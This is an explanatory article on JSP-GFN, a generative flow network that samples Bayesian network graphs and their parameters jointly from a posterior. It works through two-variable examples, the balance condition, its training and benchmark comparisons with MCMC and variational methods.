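# JSP-GFN: Joint Bayesian Inference of Causal Structure and Parameters

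## Why infer a range of causal models instead of one

JSP-GFN (Joint Structure and Parameters GFlowNet) is a machine-learning method that infers from data which variables in a system depend on which others, and how. Many methods for this task return a single model, but JSP-GFN trains a neural network that can generate any number of candidate models, each with a frequency roughly equal to its probability given the data and the user's prior assumptions. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

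Tristan Deleu, the first author, was then a doctoral student at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute. His co-authors are Mizu Nishikawa-Toomey, Jithendaraa Subramanian, Esmeralda S. Whitammer, Laurent Charlin and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, who supervised Deleu's thesis, argues that a safe AI should keep track of its uncertainty about how the world works.

### Bayesian networks and Bayes' rule

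The candidate models are Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows join variables without ever forming a loop, and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. Biologists use such networks to describe how proteins in a cell affect one another, and medical researchers use them to reason from symptoms to diseases. Multiplying the separate distributions gives the probability of all the variables together:

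P(X₁, …, X_d | θ, G) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ in G; θᵢ)

Here G is the graph, d is the number of variables, and θ is the set of parameters, the numbers that determine each distribution. In a linear Gaussian network, the simplest case for continuous measurements, each variable equals a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and the parameters are the weights. The formula also holds if a small neural network computes each variable's distribution from its parents, in which case θ consists of the weights of all these networks.

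The missing arrows make the model compact. An arbitrary distribution over 20 yes-or-no variables takes about a million numbers to specify, but 80 are enough if no variable has more than two parents.

Usually nobody knows the graph or the parameters in advance. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of the two in the light of a dataset D:

P(G, θ | D) = P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G) / P(D)

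The left-hand side is the joint posterior. On the right, P(D | θ, G) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if G and θ were the true model. P(G) and P(θ | G) are the priors, which express what the user considers plausible before seeing data. A user who cares only about the graph can average over the parameters to get the marginal posterior, P(G | D).

The product in the numerator is usually easy to compute for any one candidate. The denominator, P(D), is hard to compute because it sums that product over every graph and every setting of its parameters. There are 25 possible DAGs for three variables and 29,281 for five. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers JSP-GFN at length, puts the number at about 10¹⁸ for ten variables and about 10⁷² for twenty. A generative flow network (GFlowNet), the kind of neural network JSP-GFN uses, can learn to sample from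 the posterior using only the numerator, which is called the reward in this setting.

### How the best graph misleads

One reason to infer a range of causal models, rather than search for the single highest-scoring graph, is that data are limited. In their simulations, Deleu and colleagues use 100 observations to infer graphs on 20 variables, which form 190 pairs that an arrow might join. With so few observations, the top graph may score highest by chance because it fits noise in the data. Other graphs may score almost as well, but a search for the maximum discards them. More data reduce this problem because, if the true model is among the candidates, the posterior concentrates around it or around the graphs that are indistinguishable from it.

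The more serious problem is that some DAGs are indistinguishable because they are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent if neither gives further information about the other once certain other variables are known. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and the same cases in which two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are all equivalent because in each of them A and C are independent once B is known. A → B ← C is not equivalent to them because A and C start out independent and become dependent once B is known.

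With two variables, a line of algebra shows why direction drops out:

P(A) P(B | A) = P(A, B) = P(B) P(A | B)

The left side is the factorization for A → B, and the right side is the one for B → A. Unless the form of the distributions is restricted, any data that fit one model fit the other equally well, however many observations there are.

The two graphs imply different effects when somebody intervenes on a variable. Deleu illustrates this with the weather and a barometer. High pressure readings go with good weather, so either variable helps to predict the other, and a record of both is compatible with an arrow in either direction. But pushing the barometer's needle upwards does not improve the weather. In a causal model, setting a variable by hand deletes the arrows into it and leaves every other variable's conditional distribution unchanged. Forcing the needle therefore has no effect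 on the weather if the arrow runs from weather to barometer, but if the arrow runs the other way, it changes the weather as much as seeing that reading changes one's forecast.

A method that returns one graph from an equivalence class chooses arbitrarily among graphs that make conflicting predictions about the effects of actions. Deleu warns that the resulting causal predictions can be unsafe, "or even confidently wrong".

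### Two variables, three graphs

Suppose a researcher measures two variables, A and B, and finds them correlated. Three DAGs are possible: no arrow, A → B, and B → A. Assume that all three have equal prior probability and that Markov equivalent graphs, here A → B and B → A, have equal likelihood. If the rewards after averaging over the parameters are 1, 4.5 and 4.5, dividing each by the total of 10 gives posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45.

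| Graph | Reward | Posterior probability | Does setting A change B? | Does setting B change A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 1 | 0.10 | No | No |
| A → B | 4.5 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| B → A | 4.5 | 0.45 | No | Yes |

An arrow between A and B exists with probability 0.90, and its two possible directions are equally likely. A researcher who commits to either direction is wrong with probability 0.55, because the opposite direction has probability 0.45 and no arrow has probability 0.10.

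If many more observations arrive and the rewards become 1, 450 and 450, the probability of the graph without an arrow drops to about 0.001, but choosing either of the other two graphs is still wrong half the time. To break the tie, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting A at random and watching whether B responds. The posterior helps in planning such an experiment because it shows that the remaining uncertainty is about the arrow's direction rather than its existence.

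Whether the two arrows tie exactly depends on the choice of likelihood. BGe, the standard score for linear Gaussian networks, rates equivalent graphs equally. Deleu and colleagues note that the different model they used in a small test on five variables breaks such ties. It fixes the noise at the same known variance σ² for every variable. If A → B with weight θ, then A has variance σ² and B has variance (1 + θ²)σ², so the variable that fluctuates more has to be the effect. This difference in variance is evidence about direction only because the model assumes equal noise. Other assumptions can also make a single graph identifiable, such as non-linear relations with additive Gaussian noise, or linear relations with non-Gaussian noise.

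### Keeping the parameters in

The rewards in the example had the parameters averaged out. In general that means computing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a graph averaged over all its possible parameters:

P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) dθ

This integral has a closed form only when the prior and the likelihood have compatible algebraic forms. The few models that qualify are linear Gaussian networks with a suitable prior, networks of discrete variables with Dirichlet priors (a standard prior for tables of probabilities), and non-linear models that use Gaussian processes. Networks whose distributions come from neural networks do not qualify. In one of the JSP-GFN simulations, on 20 variables, the neural networks have 2,220 parameters in total, and no formula gives the average over all possible values of these parameters.

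Inferring the graph and parameters jointly avoids the integral over θ. The sampler proposes a graph and specific values for θ, so computing P(D | θ, G) takes only one pass through the data. The user also gets the parameters, which are needed to answer questions about the size of an effect. The graph alone doesn't show whether one more unit of A adds 0.01 or 10 units to B.

The joint space of graphs and parameters is awkward to search because graphs are discrete, parameters are continuous, and the number of parameters changes with the graph. In a linear version of the two-variable example, the graph without an arrow has no weight to estimate, and each of the others has one. A linear model on 20 variables can have from 0 to 190 weights, depending on its DAG. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the traditional way to sample from a posterior, makes small changes to one candidate to reach the next, and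 it needs special moves whenever adding or deleting an arrow changes the number of parameters. Partly for this reason, researchers have given the joint posterior much less attention than the marginal posterior over graphs.

### When an arrow stands for a cause

The title of the JSP-GFN paper deliberately uses "graphical structure" instead of "causal structure". In an appendix on broader impact, Deleu and colleagues caution that without further assumptions, the relationships in a learned Bayesian network are statistical associations and in general not causal. They extend the caution to every other structure-learning method they compare against. Data from interventions can justify a causal reading, as can assumptions about the form of the relationships, like the equal noise above. They claim a more modest benefit for the Bayesian approach, that averaging over all the models that could explain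 the data does less harm than trusting one of them.

A posterior over DAGs assigns probability only to the graphs the user has allowed, so it can strongly favor some of them even when all are wrong. The figure of 0.55 in the example presupposes that one of the three graphs is correct. A hidden common cause of A and B would make them correlate with no arrow between them, and none of the three graphs includes one. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method closely related to JSP-GFN, explicitly assumes that no such hidden causes exist. DAGs also cannot represent feedback loops, which occur in cells. The JSP-GFN paper includes a test on 11 proteins in immune cells, using data from experiments that perturbed the cells. Such data can support causal claims, but because of the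 feedback loops, the paper advises interpreting even these graphs carefully.

### From graphs to whole models

JSP-GFN is the third in a line of methods. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, DAG-GFlowNet, which samples graphs but does not infer their parameters. It starts from a graph with no arrows and adds one arrow at a time, without creating a cycle, until it selects a stop action. Its reward is P(D | G) P(G), which includes the marginal likelihood P(D | G), so it works only for models where that likelihood can be computed.

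DAG-GFlowNet showed that a GFlowNet can retain equivalent graphs on real data. Deleu compares 1,000 samples from each of several methods on 853 measurements of the same 11 proteins, using the score that treats equivalent graphs alike. The DAG-GFlowNet samples covered several equivalence classes and included different graphs from the same class. BCD Nets, which also aims to approximate the posterior, produced only two distinct graphs, so a Bayesian method evidently may not preserve the range of models that the data allow.

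The second method, VBG, also learns the parameters. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues train a GFlowNet to learn a distribution over graphs while holding the distribution over parameters fixed, then update the parameters while holding the distribution over graphs fixed, and repeat. They developed VBG for linear Gaussian networks, where the parameter update has an exact formula. VBG uses one shared Gaussian distribution for the weights into each variable, whatever the graph, and sets a weight to zero where the graph has no arrow. But the right weight on A as a parent of C often depends on whether B is also a parent of C. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that this simplification biases the parameters, and through them the graphs, although a later revision of their paper reports better results than JSP-GFN on simulated linear networks of 20 variables.

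JSP-GFN builds directly on DAG-GFlowNet and needs no alternation. The five researchers behind VBG wrote it with Whitammer, who had led the 2022 work on subtrajectory balance, the equation that JSP-GFN's training adapts. A single GFlowNet first builds the graph arrow by arrow, as DAG-GFlowNet does. It then draws parameters from a distribution that depends on the finished graph, so the weight on A can depend on whether B is also a parent. The reward is P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G), the numerator of Bayes' rule, which contains no integral.

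## Building and training the sampler

A generative flow network builds an object in small random steps. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until each finished object appears with probability proportional to its reward. In a tutorial, Bengio, Whitammer and Jain (2022) use the example of building a Lego boat. The sampler should be able to produce every boat-like structure, with better ones appearing more often, instead of only the best one. Many sequences of bricks lead to the same boat, so training also has to prevent an object from appearing more often just because there are more ways to build it.

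Each finished sample in JSP-GFN is a pair (G, θ) of a graph and its parameters, which together form a candidate model of the data. A neural network with weights φ does the sampling, and training changes only φ, not θ.

### Choosing the reward

The user first chooses a likelihood and two priors, which together define the reward:

R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G)

For their linear simulations, Deleu and colleagues assume Normal noise with variance 0.01, put a Normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on every weight, and give all DAGs the same prior probability. Giving every graph equal probability makes some numbers of arrows more likely than others. Of the 25 DAGs on three variables, one has no arrows, six have one, twelve have two and six have three. A user who expects few arrows can choose a prior P(G) that favors sparse graphs.

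The likelihood can be any formula that a computer can evaluate for a given G and θ. When a small neural network predicts each variable from its parents, the program multiplies the inputs from all other variables by zero. For protein measurements sorted into three activity levels, the network outputs a probability for each level. Gene-activity data contain many readings of exactly zero, so the model for these data assigns some probability to zero and otherwise uses a Normal distribution centered on the network's prediction.

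### Adding arrows

Every sample starts from the graph with no arrows, G₀. At each step, the sampling network takes the current graph as input and outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow it could add. A mask, a table of zeros and ones, rules out arrows that already exist or would close a loop.

Adding an arrow from u to v closes a loop exactly when a path already leads from v to u, so the program keeps a record of which variables can reach which others. For example, after it adds A → B and B → C, A can reach C, so the mask blocks C → A. The only arrow that can still be added among these three variables is A → C. Deleu shows that updating the record after each new arrow takes on the order of d² operations for d variables, while rebuilding it from scratch takes on the order of d³.

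The same mask can limit the number of parents by blocking further arrows into any variable that has reached the limit. The mask guarantees this limit, while a prior that favors sparse graphs only makes dense graphs less likely. Biologists can also use the mask to allow arrows only out of genes they consider candidate regulators. If no arrow is available, the program sets the probability of stopping to 1. A DAG on d variables has at most d(d − 1)/2 arrows, so the process always ends.

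The sampling network begins with a graph network, which passes information between connected variables. Self-attention layers follow, in which the description of each variable can draw on those of all the others. The output is one vector g for the whole graph and three vectors, uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ, for each variable i. A further small network turns g into the probability of stopping. If the process continues, the probability of adding i → j is proportional to

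mᵢⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ)

where mᵢⱼ is the mask's entry for that arrow. Each variable has one vector for its role as a source and another for its role as a target, so i → j and j → i can have different probabilities.

### Drawing the parameters

Once the process stops, the network uses wᵢ to compute the mean and variance of a Normal distribution, and draws θᵢ, the parameters that govern variable i, from it. It draws each variable's parameters independently. This doesn't reduce accuracy if the parameters of different variables are also independent in the prior, because they are then independent in the true posterior for a given graph.

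The parameters of a single variable, however, can be correlated in the posterior. Suppose that A and B are both parents of C and tend to rise and fall together. The data may then determine the sum of their two weights well but the individual weights poorly, so that a higher weight on A goes with a lower weight on B. A Normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix has only a separate variance for each weight, so it cannot represent this trade-off. A full covariance matrix can, and in the linear Gaussian model it matches the form of the exact posterior. But the network then has to predict more entries, 190 instead of 19 for a variable with 19 parents. Deleu and colleagues use the diagonal version by default and try the full one only on graphs of five variables.

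The network starts again from G₀ for each new sample, so it doesn't need the special moves that Markov chain Monte Carlo requires. A user who wants only graphs can skip the parameter step.

### The balance condition

The "flow" in the name refers to a quantity that enters at G₀ and divides among the possible next steps in proportion to their probabilities. In a correctly trained GFlowNet, the flow that arrives at each finished object equals its reward. For a single step from a state s to a state s′, this requires

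F(s) P(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′)

Here F is the flow through a state, P(s′ | s) is the probability of stepping forward from s to s′, and P_B(s | s′) is the backward probability, the share of the flow into s′ that comes from s. Multiplying the equations for consecutive steps cancels the intermediate flows and leaves an equation relating the first and last states, called subtrajectory balance. *Trajectory balance*, a 2022 paper led by Whitammer, introduced this equation and extended it to paths that go backward and then forward.

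JSP-GFN uses paths of exactly this kind. They start at a finished pair (G, θ), step back to G without parameters, add one arrow to reach G′, and end at a finished pair (G′, θ′). Since the flow at each end is simply the reward, the network does not have to learn F:

R(G′, θ′) P_B(G | G′) P(θ | G) = R(G, θ) P(G′ | G) P(θ′ | G′)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ and θ′ are any parameter settings for G and G′.
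- P(G′ | G) is the probability of not stopping at G, times the probability of then choosing the arrow that turns G into G′.
- P(θ | G) is the probability of stopping at G, times the Normal density at θ. Summed over all θ, it therefore gives the probability of stopping and not 1.
- P(θ′ | G′) is the same quantity for G′.
- P_B(G | G′) is 1/K if G′ has K arrows, since removing any one of them gives a possible previous graph.

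Deleu and colleagues could have chosen backward probabilities other than 1/K. A graph with K arrows can be built in K! orders, and using 1/K spreads the graph's probability evenly over them.

The condition mixes probabilities of graphs with densities of continuous parameters, which the original GFlowNet theory did not cover. *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (2023), by Salem Lahlou, Deleu and others, extended the theory to continuous and mixed objects.

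### Balance in the two-variable example

In the example with variables A and B, the rewards averaged over the parameters were 1 for no arrow and 4.5 for an arrow in either direction. In a linear version with known noise, the graph without an arrow has no weight, so its reward is 1. The graph A → B has one weight, θ′, and its reward is 4.5 p(θ′), where p is the posterior density of the weight given that graph.

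The correct policy stops at once with probability 0.10 and adds each arrow with probability 0.45. After one arrow no other is possible, so the network has to stop, and it should then draw θ′ from p. Since the new graph has a single arrow, P_B is 1. The two sides of the condition are:

- Left: 4.5 p(θ′) × 1 × 0.10 = 0.45 p(θ′)
- Right: 1 × 0.45 × p(θ′) = 0.45 p(θ′)

By symmetry the condition also holds for B → A. An untrained network might instead give each of the three options probability 1/3. The left side would then be 1.5 p(θ′) and the right side 0.33 p(θ′), a ratio of 4.5. To correct the imbalance, training has to make stopping less likely and adding the arrow more likely.

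### Why local balance is enough

Balance on paths of a single fixed length does not in general guarantee the right distribution. Deleu gives a counterexample with five states. The sampler starts at s₀, moves to s₁, and then either finishes at s₂ or passes through s₃ and finishes at s₄. The rewards are 2 at s₂ and 1 at s₄, so a correct sampler finishes at s₂ two-thirds of the time. A policy that chooses between the two branches with equal probability is wrong, but it satisfies every balance equation for two-step paths if the flows at s₀ to s₄ are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The two-step paths from s₀ end at s₂ or s₃, so no equation relates the flow at s₁ to the flow at s₀.

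JSP-GFN also imposes balance on paths of one length, three steps, so it needs a proof of its own. Theorem 3.1 in the JSP-GFN paper states that if the condition holds for all such paths, the network samples each pair (G, θ) with probability proportional to R(G, θ). The proof starts by rearranging the condition:

P(G′ | G) / P_B(G | G′) = [R(G′, θ′) / P(θ′ | G′)] ÷ [R(G, θ) / P(θ | G)]

Write this equation for every step of one route from G₀ to some graph G, and multiply the equations together. The bracket for each graph along the way appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only the two ends remain:

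product of forward probabilities = c × [R(G, θ) / P(θ | G)] × product of backward probabilities

where c = P(θ₀ | G₀) / R(G₀, θ₀). Next, add up this equation over all routes to G. The left side becomes the total probability of reaching G. On the right, the products of backward probabilities sum to 1, because removing arrows one by one from G always leads back to G₀ by some route. Multiplying both sides by P(θ | G) gives

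P(reaching G) × P(θ | G) = c × R(G, θ)

The left side is the probability of sampling the pair. The value of c does not depend on θ₀, because if G′ and θ′ stay fixed while θ varies, the balance condition keeps R(G, θ) / P(θ | G) constant for any given graph G, including G₀. Since all the probabilities must sum to 1, c equals 1/P(D). In the example, c is 0.10/1, or one-tenth, which matches the total reward of 10. The sampler therefore accounts for P(D), the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule, although training never computes it.

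### The training loop

The theorem assumes exact balance everywhere, which a neural network can only approximate. Training minimizes the average of the squared log-ratio:

L(φ) = average of ( log [ R(G′, θ′) P_B(G | G′) P(θ | G) / ( R(G, θ) P(G′ | G) P(θ′ | G′) ) ] )²

The loss is zero when the two sides agree. For the untrained network in the example, it is (log 4.5)², or about 2.26. The published algorithm repeats these steps until training converges:

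1. Starting from the current graph, sample whether to stop. If so, go back to the empty graph. If not, sample an arrow, add it, and store the pair of graphs (G, G′) in memory.
2. After several such moves, pick a random batch of stored pairs.
3. For each pair, draw new parameters θ and θ′ from the network's current Normal distributions.
4. Compute the rewards and the loss, and adjust φ to reduce the loss.

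Some stored pairs come from earlier versions of the network. Training on them is valid because the condition has to hold for every pair of graphs, however often the current network would visit them. Reusing old pairs also exposes the network to a wider range of graphs. DAG-GFlowNet, the predecessor that samples only graphs, widens this range further by choosing its steps entirely at random at first, then gradually relying more on the network.

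Storing the parameters as well would take far more memory, since one model can have thousands of them. They also cannot be chosen uniformly at random, as arrows can, because a uniform distribution is not well defined for numbers without bounds. Drawing them anew avoids both problems, but the program must then recompute the rewards at each update.

Deleu reports a difficulty with the probability of stopping. It is part of P(θ | G) on one side of the condition and P(θ′ | G′) on the other, so the network can shrink both stopping probabilities together with little effect on the balance. In DAG-GFlowNet, this made the sampler keep adding arrows until no more would fit, whatever the reward. Only graphs with no room for another arrow, where the program forces a stop, fix the scale of these probabilities. Reaching such a graph takes one arrow in the two-variable example but 190 with 20 variables,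 and training rarely gets that far. Deleu's remedy is a target network, a copy of the network whose weights change only periodically. The copy evaluates the stopping probability at G′, which keeps it from shrinking along with the one at G. Deleu recommends the same remedy for JSP-GFN.

### No gradient through the parameters

The sampled θ depends on φ because the network computes the mean and variance of the distribution θ is drawn from. An ordinary gradient would therefore include the effect of φ on θ, and through θ on the reward. Deleu and colleagues exclude this effect by treating the sampled θ as a constant.

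The justification comes from comparing two parameter settings for the same graph. As in the proof, balance makes log R(G, θ) − log P(θ | G) constant in θ, so its slope is zero:

∇_θ log P(θ | G) = ∇_θ log R(G, θ)

This equation is the basis of score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. Score matching fits a distribution by matching the slopes of its log-density, which do not depend on the normalizing constant. When the equation holds, the part of the gradient that passes through θ is zero, so blocking it has no effect. Early in training the equation does not hold, and blocking that part changes the gradient. Deleu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the difference between the two slopes when there are many variables or the model is non-linear. The 2023 work on continuous GFlowNets also recommended blocking gradients through the reward.

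### Training on part of the data

Computing the reward takes a pass through all N observations, which becomes slow for large datasets. JSP-GFN can instead use a random mini-batch of M observations and scale up their contribution:

log R̂(G, θ) = log P(θ | G) + log P(G) + (N/M) × sum of log P(x | G, θ) over the mini-batch

This estimate equals the true log-reward on average because the observations are independent given G and θ, so the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per observation.

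The same shortcut does not work for methods that infer only the graph. Tosses of a coin are independent if its bias is known, but if the bias is unknown, each toss gives information about it and so about the other tosses. Similarly, observations are not independent given G alone, because each one gives information about the unknown θ. The log marginal likelihood, log P(D | G), therefore does not split into a separate term for each observation. Both DAG-GFlowNet and VBG, which alternates between learning graphs and parameters, have to use the whole dataset.

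Proposition 3.2 in the JSP-GFN paper proves that when the reward is estimated from a mini-batch, the expected loss is at least as large as the loss on the full data. Deleu and colleagues present this as showing that minimizing one also minimizes the other, but an upper bound can have its minimum somewhere else. Their Proposition C.1 justifies the claim for the squared loss. It proves that the mini-batch gradient equals the full-data gradient on average, and that the expected mini-batch loss differs from the full-data loss only by the variance of the estimated log-ratio of rewards. That variance does not depend on φ when the sampled parameters are treated as constants, so both losses have the same minima.

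In practice, however, Deleu and colleagues train with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that extreme errors do not dominate. Proposition 3.2 still applies because the Huber loss is convex, but Proposition C.1 does not. Suppose the true log-ratio is 0.5 and the mini-batch noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, giving 2.5 or −1.5. The squared loss, with the conventional factor of one half, has a gradient equal to the log-ratio, so its gradients average to the correct value of 0.5. A Huber loss that becomes linear at 1 caps the two gradients at 1 and −1. These average to zero, so training would not correct the error. Larger mini-batches reduce the noise and therefore this bias.

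Mini-batches reduce the computation per update, but a large dataset is still hard to learn from. If adding an arrow improves the log-likelihood by 0.1 per observation, the total improvement over 4,200 observations is 420, and the network has to match a ratio of e⁴²⁰ between rewards. Dividing the log-rewards by a constant would make them easier to fit but change the target distribution. In the two-variable example, dividing the log-rewards by 2 changes the rewards from 1, 4.5 and 4.5 to 1, 2.12 and 2.12, which raises the probability of no arrow from 0.10 to 0.19. Deleu suggests starting with a large divisor and lowering it to 1 during training.

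## Checking whether the samples match the true posterior

A trained network satisfies the balance condition only approximately, and a low training loss shows only that the condition nearly holds for the pairs of graphs visited during training. Deleu and colleagues therefore also compare JSP-GFN with the exact posterior on small problems. On larger problems, they compare the probability of each sample with its reward and measure how well the sampled models predict new data.

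### Comparison with the exact posterior

With five variables, a computer can score every possible DAG. If the model is linear and Gaussian with known noise, the posterior over each graph's weights has an exact formula. Deleu and colleagues generated 20 datasets of 100 observations from random networks with five arrows on average. They drew the weights and the noise from the same distributions that the model assumes. They then compared each possible arrow's exact posterior probability with its probability under JSP-GFN. The root-mean-square error was 0.018.

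The JSP-GFN paper also reports results for seven other methods on the same data. BCD Nets, VBG and DiBS fit an approximate posterior by optimization. B-GES and B-PC resample the dataset many times and search for a single graph for each resample. MH-MC³ and Gibbs-MC³ are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. MH-MC³ updates the graph and parameters together, while Gibbs-MC³ alternates between them.

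| Method | Error in arrow probabilities | Correlation with exact probabilities | Parameter score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 | −4.91 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 | 70.4 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 | 124 |
| B-GES | 0.263 | 0.635 | 156 |
| B-PC | 0.305 | 0.570 | 157 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 | 9,490 |
| MH-MC³ | 0.357 | 0.067 | 539 |
| Gibbs-MC³ | 0.357 | 0.028 | 902,000 |

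The MCMC results look like a failure of these particular runs. MCMC converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but here its estimates had almost no correlation with the exact values. The chains probably did not move freely among the graphs. The JSP-GFN paper does not report how long they ran, so the comparison cannot show that MCMC is worse in general. In this linear model, a formula gives the marginal likelihood, so a user could run MCMC on the graphs alone and avoid the difficult moves between parameter spaces.

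The parameter score is the average of −log P(θ | G, D) over the sampled models, where P is the exact posterior. It can be negative because the density of a continuous parameter can exceed 1. A sampler that always returned the most probable parameters would score lower than a correct sampler, by 0.5 for a single Normally distributed weight, although Deleu and colleagues write that correct sampling minimizes the score. The score therefore penalizes parameters where the posterior density is low, but it doesn't penalize overconfidence.

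The test also contains few of the ties between equivalent graphs that make causal inference hard, because the model assumes equal noise, which breaks them. This may have put B-GES at a disadvantage, since its search treats equivalent graphs alike. Its error was only 0.129 for predicting whether one variable belongs to another's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents), which is the same in equivalent graphs. JSP-GFN's error was 0.019.

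### An independent test of the predecessor

Exact arrow probabilities can be computed for up to about 20 variables if the marginal likelihood has a closed form. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) used them to test DAG-GFlowNet in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*. They simulated 1,000 observations from each of several standard networks of discrete variables, trained DAG-GFlowNet five times per dataset with its default settings, and recorded the largest error in any arrow's probability.

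On a network of 8 variables, the best runs gave good estimates but others did not. On a network of 11 variables, even the best runs were inaccurate. With 17 or more variables, the program froze and made no progress in 12 hours. Nikzad and colleagues' MCMC program, Gibby, quickly came close to the best accuracy possible for its number of samples. Gibby occasionally redraws all the parents of a variable at once, a larger change than adding or removing one arrow.

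The result is relevant to JSP-GFN because Deleu shows that JSP-GFN's balance condition reduces to DAG-GFlowNet's when the parameters come from their exact posterior. Errors in learning which arrows to add could therefore occur in both. But JSP-GFN uses a different neural network. The software or its settings may also have caused the freeze, since Deleu ran DAG-GFlowNet on 20 continuous variables without one. Gibby cannot replace JSP-GFN when neural networks define the model, because it needs a marginal likelihood that is quick to compute.

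### Comparing probability with reward

When the exact posterior is out of reach, a user can still check the relation between a sample's probability and its reward. If JSP-GFN is accurate, then

log P(sampling G, θ) = log R(G, θ) − log P(D)

Since log P(D) is the same for every sample, a plot of log-probability against log-reward should be a straight line with slope 1.

The reward is easy to compute, but the probability of reaching G is a sum over every order in which the network could have added G's arrows. A graph with 40 arrows has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders. To estimate the sum, Deleu and colleagues sample some of these orders by removing arrows from G at random, then average their probabilities and multiply by the number of orders. A few orders can make up most of the sum, so they first search for the most probable ones, add their probabilities exactly, and use random orders only to estimate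 the remainder.

The slope across 1,000 samples was close to 1 for a non-linear model on 20 variables, fitted to 100 observations. It was also close to 1 for 100 of the measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, but fell to 0.78 with all 4,200 training measurements. At that slope, JSP-GFN spreads its probability too evenly among the models it finds. If one model has a reward 22,000 times that of another, JSP-GFN samples it only about 2,500 times as often. This fits the difficulty that GFlowNets have with large datasets.

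Deleu and colleagues fit the line with RANSAC, which makes the check more lenient because it looks for a line that fits a large group of points and ignores outliers. The slope can therefore be near 1 even when some samples have badly wrong probabilities, so it helps to inspect the whole plot.

### When a graph is missing

A more serious weakness is that the plot contains only models that the sampler produced. In the example with variables A and B, suppose that a faulty sampler never proposes A → B but is otherwise correct:

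| Graph | Reward | True posterior | Faulty sampler | Sampler's probability ÷ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B → A | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| A → B | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The first two graphs have the same ratio of probability to reward, so the slope on the sampler's own output is exactly 1, even though the sampler misses 45% of the posterior. The line's intercept is wrong, since it corresponds to a total reward of 5.5 instead of 10, but detecting this would require knowing the total reward, P(D). Deleu and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only around the modes that JSP-GFN has found.

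The check is stronger if the plot also includes models from other sources. The user can compute the reward and sampling probability of any graph and parameters, even ones JSP-GFN did not generate. These models could come from another inference method or from reversing arrows in sampled graphs and refitting the parameters. In the example, A → B would have a high reward but zero sampling probability, which would expose the fault. Training the network several times from different starting weights can also help, since disagreement between runs means at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs may miss the same graph.

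A sampler is more likely to miss graphs if it learns only from its own output, because it gets no feedback on graphs it never proposes. Deleu shows this with GFlowNets that sample graphs on five variables, measuring their distance from the exact posterior on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With trajectory balance, an objective that uses the complete sequence of moves that builds a graph, training on the network's own samples gave a distance of 0.277. Adding random exploration reduced it to 0.0005. JSP-GFN's memory of earlier moves serves a similar purpose, but Deleu expects that simple random exploration will not be enough when the number of graphs is very large.

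Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a bound in which the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the gap between the sampling distribution and the target. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the balance loss to the error in the distribution of finished objects and extends the analysis to subtrajectory balance. Its setting is discrete, so its results do not directly cover JSP-GFN's continuous parameters.

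*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) found that popular training objectives can give too little credit to the parts of an object most responsible for its reward. Deleu argues that DAG-GFlowNet's balance condition assigns credit better because it compares the rewards before and after each added arrow. JSP-GFN uses a very similar condition.

### Predicting new data

The third check works at any scale. It measures the negative log-likelihood of data not used in training, averaged over the sampled models. Lower values mean the models gave the new data a higher probability.

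Deleu and colleagues simulated 20 datasets from random networks with 20 variables and an average of 40 arrows, using 100 observations for training and 100 for testing. On linear models, JSP-GFN predicted best, with VBG close behind. This ranking is unsettled because a later revision of the VBG paper reports better results for VBG. On non-linear models, JSP-GFN performed about as well as DiBS and was competitive with MH-MC³. The non-linear comparison also included Gibbs-MC³ but left out BCD Nets, VBG, B-GES and B-PC, mostly because they handle only linear models.

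For the protein data, the test set was 1,200 measurements from two experimental conditions absent from training. For the gene-expression data, Deleu and colleagues used 2,628 observations of 61 genes and a model with 61,671 parameters, and again tested on interventions absent from training.

| Method | Proteins (11 variables) | Gene expression (61 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 2.679 × 10⁴ | 2.651 × 10⁵ |
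| MH-MC³ | 2.578 × 10⁴ | 1.073 × 10⁶ |
| Gibbs-MC³ | 3.490 × 10⁵ | 4.882 × 10⁶ |

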